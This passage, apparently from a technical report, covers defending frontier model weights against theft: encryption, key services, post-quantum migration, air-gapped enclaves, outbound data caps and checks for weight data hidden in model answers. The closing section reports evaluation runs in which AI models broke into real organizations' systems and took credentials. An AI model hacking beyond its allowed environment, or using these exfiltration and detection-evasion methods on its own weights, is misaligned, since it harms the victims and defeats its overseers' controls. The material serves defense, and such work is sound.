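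Access controls cannot rule out theft by people who are supposed to have access. As of February 2026, Anthropic's protections did not cover sophisticated insiders, a group in which the company includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Hardware keys and second approvals make theft by such people harder to commit and easier to trace, but do not prevent it. The outsiders who leaked the Meta and Mistral models had also been given access, so even a perfect login system would have let them in.

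## Encrypting weights in storage and between machines and sites

The weight store's access rules don't stop a technician from pulling a disk out of a rack or tapping a cable. Encrypting data, another tactic in the resist group, protects the weights in both cases. It scrambles the file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. The usual cipher is AES, whose longest keys are 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Nobody has published a practical way to break it, so a thief who wants encrypted weights will try to steal the keys.

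### Encrypting the stored file

A weight store normally uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs operations with its keys but never outputs them. For the example model, the sequence looks like this:

1. The store asks the key service for a new data key. The service generates 32 random bytes and returns them twice, once in readable form and once encrypted under the master key.
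2. The store cuts the 2 TB file into 2,000 pieces of 1 GB and encrypts each one with the data key. It adds a tag to each piece, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key.
3. The store saves the encrypted data key next to the pieces and wipes the readable one from memory.
4. When an inference job starts, it fetches the pieces and sends the encrypted data key to the key service, together with its own certificate.
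5. The key service checks its policy, which lists the jobs that may open this model version. If the job is on the list, the module decrypts the data key and the service sends it to the job.
6. The job decrypts the pieces and rejects any whose tag does not match.

In step 2, the file needs to be split into at least 30 pieces because GCM, the most common way of using AES, can encrypt at most about 69 GB under one starting value. Each piece needs a different starting value. If two pieces share one, an attacker can cancel out the encryption and see how the pieces differ. The tag should also cover the piece's number and the model version. Otherwise an attacker could swap in a piece of an older checkpoint that used the same key.

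With two layers of keys, the company can replace the master key by re-encrypting the 32-byte data key instead of 2 TB of weights. It can retire an old 14 TB checkpoint by destroying its data key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Accidentally losing the master key would also make the weights unreadable, so the company needs a spare in a second module or a backup split among custodians. Replacing the master key does not help once a data key has leaked, because a thief with the old encrypted file and the old data key can still read the weights.

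Apart from the cutting into pieces, none of this differs from how a bank encrypts its records. For stored weights, the tactic carries over.

### Who can obtain the key

Encryption lets a company guard a 32-byte key instead of 2 TB of weights. That helps if someone steals a disk, but it also gives up the protection that the weights' size provides. An engineer can photograph a data key or memorize its 64 characters, and a limit on outbound traffic that would stop the file won't stop the key. A thief can collect the encrypted file slowly from wherever the company guards it least, perhaps a backup site, and then get the key out in one short message.

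An attacker who controls a program running under the name "inference, model 7" can get the data key without breaking into the tamper-resistant hardware module. The program sends the key service the same request as every legitimate job. The service answers such a request every 43 seconds, so one more doesn't stand out. An administrator who can add a name to the policy can also get the key this way.

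Someone who can request the key therefore gains as much as someone who holds it, except that a request leaves a log entry and the company can refuse the next one. Logging and refusal only help if the company notices the attacker before the first request succeeds, because once attackers have the key, they can use it for as long as a copy encrypted with it exists.

Many storage services encrypt files automatically and decrypt them for any caller who has permission to read them. This protects the files if a disk is lost, but not if an attacker steals an account with read permission. In the six steps above, the job needs permission from both the store and the key service. The company should have different people administer the two, so that no single administrator can get both the file and its key.

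It can also limit how much of the file each request unlocks. Each of the eleven chips that hold a running copy needs only its own share of the weights, about 182 of the 2,000 pieces. If every share has its own data key and every chip has its own identity, an attacker who hijacks one chip gets 9% of the file. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators in weight enclaves to store such keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer cannot read. The key service could then send a data key straight to the chip, and the file could stay encrypted until it reached the chip.

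### Setting up a secure channel

Both the weights and their keys have to travel between machines, which requires a secure channel, a connection that authenticates both ends and protects the contents against reading and alteration. The most common protocol is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects websites. In its current version, TLS 1.3, the two machines must first agree on a secret, even if an eavesdropper reads every message.

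The classic solution, the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, uses a public number g and a large public prime p. The inference job picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p. The weight store picks a secret number b and sends the remainder of g^b. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by p again, so both get the remainder of g^(ab). The eavesdropper has seen the two remainders sent but would need a or b to get the same result, and no published method finds either in a reasonable time if p is large enough. Most systems now do the equivalent with points on an elliptic curve, which allows shorter numbers.

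The exchange does not verify who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle could run one exchange with the job and another with the store, then read the data while passing it along. To prevent this, the store sends its certificate and signs everything the two have exchanged so far, including both public numbers. If an attacker had substituted a number, the signature check would fail. Usually only the server does this on the web, but for weights the job also signs, using the private key that matches its short-lived certificate. The store's signature matters too, because a job that loads weights from an impostor may serve a sabotaged model.

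Both sides then derive AES keys from the shared secret and delete a and b. An attacker who later steals the store's signing key can use it only to impersonate the store from then on, not to decrypt earlier traffic.

### Between chips

The fastest links connect the accelerators that share a model. A current Blackwell chip can send 900 GB per second over NVLink, Nvidia's connection for this purpose, so 2 TB would cross in a little over two seconds. In a common method of training large models, each chip stores a slice of the weights and collects the other slices from its neighbors at every step, so the complete weights cross these links thousands of times a day. During inference, the chips mostly exchange the inputs and outputs of layers, from which an eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct weights, as in the trick with the researchers' interface.

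In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in weight enclaves to use hardware to encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip connections. This includes traffic inside a rack, which data centers treated as safe for many years. They also want data to stay encrypted from its origin to the inside of the accelerator, because link encryption protects against a tap on the cable but not against a compromised host computer.

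Hardware is the only realistic option at these speeds. A server processor core encrypts several gigabytes per second with its built-in AES instructions. At 4 GB per second per core, encrypting one chip's outgoing traffic would take 225 cores.

Connections between accelerators and the host computer usually follow the PCIe standard, which includes optional encryption. Some of this traffic passes through switches, and an attacker could steal data from a switch that decrypts it before forwarding it. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* describes a mode in which switches forward the data unmodified and can never decrypt it, so an attacker who controls a switch can at best copy encrypted data. Synopsys sells chip designs for such links, so its page is a guide to the standard, not an independent test of it.

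Published speed measurements are few, and most come from vendors. In 2023, Nvidia reported roughly 4 GB per second for encrypted transfers between a processor and its H100 accelerator, limited by the processor's encryption speed. At that rate, an accelerator's 182 GB share of the weights takes about 45 seconds to load, compared with three seconds at the link's nominal 64 GB per second. A server that restarts once a day would lose about 0.05% of its time, but a job that constantly moves data between processor and accelerator would lose much more. Nvidia says its Blackwell chips, which encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, have nearly the same throughput with encryption on as with it off.

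### Between servers

TLS is best suited to the link from the weight store to an inference server, and performance is no reason to leave that link unencrypted. On the 10-gigabit link from the earlier example, encryption uses about a third of one processor core. TLS sends data in records of at most 16 kilobytes and adds 22 bytes to each, which comes to 2.7 GB for the whole file and adds two seconds to a 27-minute transfer.

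The TLS 1.3 specification recommends sending no more than about 24 million full-size records, or 390 GB, under one AES-GCM key. A 2 TB transfer over one connection is about five times that much, so the software has to change keys during the transfer. Engineers should test that it does, because few websites come near the limit on one connection and ordinary traffic will rarely exercise that code.

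The more common failure is that the encrypted channel ends too early. In many data centers, a load balancer decrypts incoming connections and forwards the contents to a server behind it. The weights are then unencrypted in the load balancer's memory, and perhaps on the cable to the server, even though the connection diagram shows TLS everywhere. If the store sends the file still encrypted under its data key, the load balancer handles only ciphertext. The data key then needs a channel that ends in the job itself.

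At SL5, the requirements for this link depend on where the cable runs. The draft places all SL5 hardware in hardened rooms called Red Zones. Any weight enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even to reach the next building, must run through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit and lines with alarms. US rules for rooms that hold secret material require this only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to encrypted traffic, which makes sense against a state that can record traffic and keep it until it can decrypt it. Within the Red Zone, they leave most cryptographic choices to existing government frameworks.

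The encryption tactic also applies to data moving between chips and servers. The cipher stays the same, but the architect has to extend the encrypted channel past the load balancer and the host computer, and buy chips that can encrypt at full speed.

### Between sites

A company below SL5 may send the whole weight file to each inference site whenever it releases a model, often over fiber that belongs to someone else. The SL5 draft prohibits this. It bars direct network connections between weight enclaves at different facilities and requires anything larger than the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. The lines between sites carry the SL5 network's other traffic, such as research code and model outputs that an attacker could use for distillation.

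Thiergart and colleagues require inline network encryptors for those lines at the facility boundary. These dedicated devices encrypt all outgoing traffic and decrypt all incoming traffic. Each must pass the US government's FIPS 140-3 tests for cryptographic devices at Level 3 or higher, out of four levels. Each connection needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. This follows the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two" for commercial products that carry classified data.

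The outer encryptor encrypts data that the inner one has already encrypted, so an attacker who breaks the outer layer must still break the inner one. If each encryptor has a 5% chance of a flaw that a given attacker can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.25%. A 1% chance of a flaw in something they share raises the total to about 1.25%, five times as high. The draft counts suppliers as different if different companies make the encryptors, but two such companies can still use the same open-source cryptography library or the same mathematics for key exchange, so a buyer should ask about both.

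Using encryptors in pairs also makes a link less reliable. An encryptor should fail closed, meaning that it stops traffic when it breaks instead of letting it through unencrypted. A link with two encryptors at each end therefore works only while all four do. If each is available 99.9% of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, twice as long as with one at each end. Spares would help, but each is another device to configure correctly, and NIST warns that diverse equipment can lead to more mistakes. The draft lists redundancy for fail-closed encryptors among its open questions.

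### Traffic recorded now and read later

Encryption in transit has a weakness that disk encryption mostly lacks. An attacker needs to record only one complete transfer, including the few kilobytes that set up the channel, and can decrypt it later if someone finds a way to break the key exchange. The recording is easy to keep until then because it fits on a portable drive, as the weights themselves do.

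Quantum computers are the best-known reason to expect the key exchange to be broken. A sufficiently large one could find the secret number a from g^a, or its equivalent on elliptic curves, but no such machine exists yet. It would weaken AES with 256-bit keys far less, so the stored file is in less danger than the transfer. Encrypting the file under its own data key before sending it does not solve the problem if the data key travels over a channel with the same weak key exchange. An attacker who recorded both transfers could break that key exchange, recover the 32-byte data key, and decrypt the file.

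Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put the deadline into a simple inequality. There is a problem if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the migration to safe algorithms will take, and z is how many years remain until someone can break the current ones. The last transfer under the old algorithms goes out in year y and has to stay secret until year x + y. If the break comes sooner, the attacker reads it too early. A transfer sent in year t is at risk if t + x is greater than z, which shows how much traffic is exposed, with negative years for the past. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

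| Secrecy needed (x) | Migration (y) | Break (z) | Transfers that an attacker could read too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 5 years | Those sent in the fourth year from now |
| 2 years | 6 months | 5 years | None |
| 10 years | 6 months | 5 years | Those of the past five years and the next six months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 1 year | Those of the past year and the next six months |

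The value of x is less obvious for weights than for medical records. A model's commercial lead may last a year or two. But if the worry is that the model can help someone build a weapon, its age matters little, and x could be ten years or more. Even a fast migration would then be too late to protect transfers that somebody has already recorded. It would only shorten the period in which the company makes more transfers with the same weakness.

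### The warnings of December 2026

Until recently, estimates of z depended mainly on progress in quantum hardware. On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners of National Security Systems, which include the US government's classified networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. One of its reasons was that AI companies had reported discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. It added that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said the advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

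Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports the government's guidance but gives no details. In a second statement, issued on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish by mid-2027, and sooner for the most critical systems.

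Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are weak. NIST's only statement names none, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. It is also unclear whether the discoveries break anything completely or only weaken some assumptions, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA (an older public-key method) or elliptic curves is affected. That advice is consistent with the remedy, post-quantum standards, which replace public-key algorithms but not AES. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but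 still recommended moving quickly.

An AI company's weight store is not normally a National Security System, so the NSA's advice does not bind it, and none of the statements mentions weight transfers. The statements still affect planning in several ways.

Estimating z has become harder because a mathematical discovery can come suddenly and stay secret, whereas people can watch quantum computers develop over years. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", so another laboratory or a state may also find them, or may already have done so. A thief who stole one of the unreleased models could presumably use it to look for these weaknesses. The theft of one model's weights would therefore threaten the encryption that protects other weights.

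Post-quantum migration should start with key exchange, because an attacker can record an exchange now and break it at any later time. Signatures on connections can wait a little, since an attacker has to forge one while the connection is being set up. Operators should migrate lines between sites before cables inside a guarded building, and should give channels that carry data keys the same top priority as those that carry the weights. Replacing TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol, should come even before this work. *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026) reports that the agency wants operators to leave that version. TLS 1.2 still allows a setup in which anyone who later steals the server's private key can decrypt all the sessions they recorded.

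To do any of this, the company has to know which algorithms it uses and where. The NSA's steps begin with an inventory of cryptographic dependencies, which for weights includes the key service, the identity service that signs the jobs' certificates, the backup software, the network encryptors and the partners' clouds. The methods to look for include some that are widely used on websites. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance tells operators to remove them.

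The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys on which a device bases all its other checks, may be difficult to update during the device's life. The SL5 draft relies on both, because its accelerators accept only firmware that matches keys the manufacturer embedded in the hardware. If those keys use RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker who can forge a signature may be able to install firmware that switches off the chip's encryption, and the company might then have to replace the accelerators. The choice of signature algorithm is therefore urgent when the company buys the chips, years before anyone can forge a signature.

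Migrating to post-quantum algorithms also carries risk, because they have had less testing than the old ones. ML-KEM is NIST's main post-quantum standard for key exchange. CyberScoop describes separate research, published by Anthropic, that reports theoretical weaknesses in ML-KEM and one other post-quantum algorithm, though not serious enough to stop using them. The NSA has announced no plans to drop ML-KEM. A cautious design runs an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM together and derives the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. At its highest strength, ML-KEM adds about 3 kilobytes to each connection, which is negligible for a 2 TB transfer.

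The reasoning behind the two-supplier rule also applies to the mathematics the encryptors use, but the rule as the draft states it does not cover this. If two encryptors from different companies both rely on elliptic curves, a break in that mathematics would defeat both. The buyer should require a different key exchange in each box and check that both have the memory and processing power to change algorithms later. In the trade press, Otto (2026) reads the NSA's advice in much the same way in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calling the ability to change algorithms, rather than faith in any one of them, the real measure of readiness.

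A company with only a few sites can use an even simpler safeguard, in which two custodians carry a random key from one site to the other and load it into the encryptors, which mix it into every session key. An attacker who recorded the traffic would then need that key to decrypt it, even if the key exchange were broken. Each pair of sites needs its own key, so the method would not work for millions of websites, but a company with five sites would need only ten keys.

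### Whether long-distance links can be secured against states

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance connections against a state, even with several validated encryptors in series. They ask for evidence either way.

Each part is strong on its own, which is a reason for optimism. AES has withstood public attack for more than two decades, carrying keys by hand removes the dependence on public-key cryptography, and governments already send classified data over commercial fiber. But governments can use encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3, and a private company can get these only with the government's cooperation. The draft also lists as an open question whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers it considers.

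However, RAND defines OC5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge. That assumption became easier to believe in 2026, when two companies found weaknesses that outside cryptographers had not published. Nobody can put a thousand kilometers of fiber in alarmed conduit, so attackers will also be able to record the traffic and send their own data down the line. The encryptor has to process incoming data before it can reject it. A flaw in that code could give attackers control of a device at the edge of the SL5 network, which is worse than a broken cipher. A second device behind the first makes this harder, but no published test shows by how much.

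Whether long-distance links can be secured matters more for training than for delivering finished models. A company can send 2 TB to a new site by courier a few times a year and hardly notice the delay. But sites that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights. If the links cannot be secured, the draft predicts that the rule on physical media will severely constrain such training or rule it out. The only workaround it mentions, which it calls speculative, is a form of training in which the sites synchronize once a day using drives carried between them.

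## Isolating the systems that hold weights and limiting outbound data

Encryption stops someone who taps a line from reading the weights, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls an inference server, because the server holds the weights in readable form and can send them anywhere its network connection leads. Two tactics from the resist group, separating entities and limiting exposure, address this risk. Both suit weights unusually well, because a connection too slow to transfer 2 TB of weights in any useful time can still carry a lot of text.

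### Dividing the network

Companies usually separate systems through network segmentation. They divide the network into zones and put a firewall or gateway between zones to allow only listed connections. In the example company, inference servers may connect to the weight store, and the gateway that handles customers' requests may send prompts to the inference servers. A laptop in the sales office may do neither, so malware on it can't reach the store's login page.

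Restricting outgoing connections matters more for weights than for most data. An inference server has no reason to contact arbitrary internet addresses, and blocking those connections removes the simplest way to send out a stolen file. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, as a result of a security drive that began in April 2026.

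Segmentation is weakest at the connections it has to allow. The gateway must accept answers from the inference servers, and a firewall cannot detect data hidden in those answers. Management tools are another weak point, because an attacker who takes over a server that installs updates in every zone can reach every zone.

### An air gap with enclaves inside it

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter. It describes an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can include offices and data centers in several cities, joined only by encrypted links. The weight enclaves are inside this network, each in a single facility and running as little software as possible. Stolen weights would therefore have to cross the boundary of the enclave and then that of the outer network.

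The design depends on keeping most work out of the enclaves:

| Work | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning | Inside an enclave | These jobs read and change the weights |
| Inference with the protected model | Inside an enclave | The chips need the weights to produce each answer |
| Interpretability research on the model's internal numbers | Inside an enclave | The research code reads the weights |
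| Writing and trying out new code | Outside, on the air-gapped network | Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave |
| Experiments that AI models design and run | Outside, on confined machines with few privileges | The code is new and nobody has fully reviewed it |
| Work with less sensitive models | Outside | Their theft would do less harm |

Suppose the protected model designs an experiment on a small test model. It writes a program of perhaps 50 kilobytes, which leaves the enclave in under a second even on a very slow link. The program runs outside and the results go back in, so the protected model's weights never have to cross the enclave's boundary.

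An air-gapped network still needs training data and software from outside. Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing anything it flags. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect content designed to manipulate an AI model. An attacker may therefore get instructions in, so the limits on outbound data must work even when inbound screening fails.

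The tactic of separating entities applies unchanged to old checkpoints, but it must be adapted for weights in use because the isolated system has to keep sending out answers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the enclave should be separated from its surroundings by rack, room or building.

### Using the file's size as a defense

The outbound limit is a fixed cap on how much data can leave an enclave per unit of time. The example 2 TB file would take 4.4 hours to leave at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and 185 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s). The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it, so it is still useful when every other control has failed.

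The cap on outbound data has to be in hardware, since an attacker who takes over a router can change a limit set in its software. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 blog post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests ways to do this. The cable could be physically unable to carry data faster than the cap. Splitters on the fiber could feed several independent counters, some from unusual manufacturers so that one hidden flaw would not disable them all. The counters can be very simple because they only add up bits.

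To choose the cap, the company decides how long a theft must take and divides:

cap = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ (time × number of enclaves)

The number of enclaves matters because an attacker who controls ten of them can take a tenth of the file from each. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a stolen copy can be much smaller than the one a company serves, so the cap must account for the smaller size. They favor a hidden mark that identifies stolen weights, but this defense helps only after the theft.

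If the company has one enclave and the smallest useful copy of the weights is the 0.5 TB 4-bit version, making the theft take two years requires a cap of about 63 kilobits per second (kbit/s). A service that sends customers 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends 400 kilobytes a second, or 3.2 Mbit/s, which is about 50 times that cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger service as its example, with 1,000 GB of traffic a day.

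| Outbound traffic | Rate | Time for 2 TB | Time for 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast link without a cap | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Large public service, 1,000 GB a day | 93 Mbit/s | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Service sending 100,000 tokens a second | 3.2 Mbit/s | 58 days | 14.5 days |
| Tight cap | 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| Cap for a two-year delay | 63 kbit/s | 8 years | 2 years |

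The limit works on its own if the total data that must leave while the weights need to stay secret is clearly less than the smallest copy worth stealing. A model that the company uses only internally can meet this condition. A cap of 63 kbit/s lets out about 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 200 employees to each receive ten tokens a second around the clock. The 100,000-token-per-second service needs a cap at least 50 times higher, and higher still for busy hours. For the large public service, the limit delays theft of the compressed copy by only half a day.

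Even a loose cap on the outbound data rate has some value. It prevents an attacker from stealing the weights in an afternoon, and an attacker who used the entire allowed rate would have to displace every customer's answers, which customers would notice.

The "limit exposure" tactic applies to weights with some changes, because the general advice becomes a numerical limit on outbound data. Thiergart and colleagues do not give a number in their draft. They say companies should set the limit according to the model's size and the attackers they expect, and they warn that a company needs other controls if its outputs are not much smaller than its weights.

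### Shrinking what has to leave

Greenblatt argued that the total output of a company's best model may be closer in size to its weights than people assume. He started from the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which training uses computing power most efficiently with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If a model generated vastly more tokens than it trained on, the company would have done better to spend more on training. He therefore expected the model to generate at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens as it trained on, and perhaps far fewer tokens than it trained on.

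For the example model, the rule gives 20 trillion training tokens. If the model handles that many tokens over its life and sends them all out, they come to 80 TB at 4 bytes each, or 40 times the size of the weights. But most of the tokens a model handles are in prompts, which don't have to be sent out, and answers compress well. If each token took only 0.1 bits, all 20 trillion would fit in 0.25 TB, half the size of the 4-bit copy of the weights.

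Greenblatt's compression scheme uses a second, weaker model that the company can afford to lose:

1. An outer data center receives the customer's prompt and passes it to an inner one, which holds the strong model.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner data center runs the weaker model over the answer and records only how the answer departs from the weaker model's predictions. A word that the weaker model predicts with near certainty costs almost nothing to send.
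4. The outer data center has the same weaker model, so it can rebuild the full answer and send it to the customer.

Only the link between the two data centers needs the cap. In small experiments for the post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, guessed that there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical theft, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

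Later measurements support part of the argument. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations using a small model adapted to different topics. When software chose the topic from the prompt alone, the compressed text was about 10% of its original size, compared with 18% without the adaptation. They measured size in bits per token, and at the 10% ratio a token takes roughly 1.5 bits instead of the 32 in the example.

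With compression, the 100,000-token service would need only 150 kbit/s. At that rate, sending out the 0.5 TB 4-bit copy would take ten months instead of two weeks, and the full file would take more than three years. Compression could therefore make a weak limit useful for this service. The large public service would still send about 17 TB a year, enough to carry the 4-bit copy 34 times. The compression is also fragile because both ends must compute exactly the same probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference between two chips can garble the rest of an answer.

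The 2026 paper also tests a more extreme scheme. A small model outside the isolated system writes the answer and asks a strong model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only 10 bits have to leave. Of the problems that the small model first failed but the strong model could solve, the small model then solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But most of this gain came from the small model checking its own work. On a test of school mathematics, it recovered 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% with the strong model's help. The strong model also had the correct answers when it replied, which it would not have in normal use. So far, the method is a poor substitute for letting the strong model write the answer.

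Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest limiting outbound data in layers, with tighter caps for more capable models and a weaker model writing the text that customers see. They add that this doesn't help if theft of the weaker model would also be too dangerous.

An easier way to reduce outbound traffic is to stop sending text that nobody reads. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before giving a short answer. If this reasoning makes up nine tenths of its output, keeping it inside the enclave cuts the traffic tenfold. The company can store the reasoning there for later inspection. But many services already hide this text from customers, so their traffic figures may include the reduction.

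### Checking that answers carry no hidden data

Where customers' traffic is too large for a cap, a company can try to reduce how much of it an attacker could use to carry out weights. An attacker who controls an inference server might use steganography, hiding weight data in the choice of words in ordinary-looking answers. The 2025 paper by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposes a way to detect this.

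The method relies on how language models choose words. At each position the model gives every token a probability, and the software picks one at random. The random choices all derive from a starting number called the seed, so the same prompt and seed should reproduce the same answer. In practice, chips add numbers in varying order and round slightly differently, which occasionally tips a close call between two tokens. In the paper's experiments this could happen at only about 2% of positions. The check works as follows:

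1. The server that handles customers' requests logs each prompt, answer and seed in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. A separate verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, draws a random sample from the log.
3. It processes each prompt and answer in a single pass, which is several times cheaper than writing the answer again.
4. At every position it works out which token the seed should have produced, and how likely rounding error is to explain any difference.
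5. Security staff investigate if too many tokens are hard to explain.

To pass the check, an attacker can vary the output only at positions where more than one token is acceptable. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, the attacker can encode an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if they could choose any token in the vocabulary.

The measured bound was looser but still strict in tests of four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic takes more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for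 a service with billions of tokens to check.

The 0.5% figure is an upper bound that assumes a very capable attacker, so real leaks would probably be slower. But it holds only if the attacker has not compromised the verification server or the log, cannot predict which answers the server will sample, and cannot send data another way, such as by varying the timing of messages. The verification server also holds another copy of the weights, which needs as much protection as the other copies.

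The 2025 paper does not explain how to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) show why such a method is needed in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They turned the earlier rule into an alarm that sounds at the first highly suspicious token. The alarm sounded on nearly every harmless stream of answers and entirely missed one of the two attacks they simulated.

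Their replacement keeps a running score, which starts at 1. They first measure how often harmless answers contain a mismatch that rounding error can hardly explain. Each later answer with such a mismatch can raise the score, and each one without can lower it, by amounts chosen so that the score does not tend to grow on harmless traffic. By a theorem from 1939, the score then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 on that traffic. With another 1 in 200 allowed for errors in the first measurement, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitoring runs.

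The new alarm caught every simulated stream from an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. Against an attacker who knew the seed, it reliably caught the faster leaks in two of the four models but almost never in the other two, where harmless mismatches were more common. It missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token for all 250 answers of the test. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker who could use every answer of the large public service would need about a year and a half to extract 0.5 TB.

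The check can greatly slow a bulk theft, but it does not protect small secrets such as a 32-byte data key. The alarm also needs new measurements whenever the prompts, the model or the serving software change. Nobody has published results for a frontier model.

The catalogue has no tactic for checking output, so the verdict on output checking for weights is "missing". Verifying message integrity detects changes to a message after it is sent, but here the sender itself may be corrupt and the message arrives exactly as sent.

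### What isolation costs

The outbound limit affects researchers first. If a researcher records the output of one layer of the example model while it reads a million tokens, with 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the data total 20 GB and take almost two days to export at 1 Mbit/s. The researcher can instead analyze the data inside the enclave and export only a chart, but every change to the analysis code needs testing and a signature, so an idea that takes an afternoon to try on an ordinary cluster could take a week.

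Greenblatt proposes giving researchers their own data center next to the inner one, with a strict cap on data sent to the outside world and a looser cap on data moving between the two centers. This speeds up their work but creates a second place where large pieces of the weights can accumulate.

The encrypted drives that the draft requires for larger transfers are slow to arrange but can move a lot of data. A full 14 TB checkpoint would take three and a half years to send at 1 Mbit/s. If two custodians carry it to another site by car in a day, the transfer averages 1.3 Gbit/s. However, each trip is an exception to the cap, because a complete copy of the weights leaves the enclave at once. The company should require two approvals for each drive, send the key separately, and erase the drive after the transfer.

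Isolation most disrupts training spread over several sites, because the sites normally combine their updates after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, they exchange updates 8,640 times a day. The draft's speculative workaround is one exchange a day by courier, but each site would then take 8,640 steps on its own, and the copies of the model would diverge. Thiergart and colleagues intend the workaround for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into producing attempts, which a site can do alone for a while, but they cite no trial of the workaround.

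This rule does little harm to a company with one very large data center. A company that has spread its chips over several regions, perhaps because no single site could supply enough electricity, may have to choose between following the rule and doing its largest training runs. If it follows the rule and its competitors don't, it could lose its lead.

Tightening isolation in an existing company also takes a lot of staff time away from other work. During the 2026 security drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. The drive covered much more than network isolation, but it gives an idea of the effort involved.

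### When the isolation is not there

The effort of isolating a network is wasted if it has an opening that nobody knows about. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic had been testing how well its Claude models could break into computers, in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

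Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The models had unobstructed access to the internet. The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until the July review. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

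Nobody stole weights in these incidents, and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. The incidents are relevant here because people had relied on a description of the network instead of testing it. Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A month later, it acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to first have the model try to escape under close supervision.

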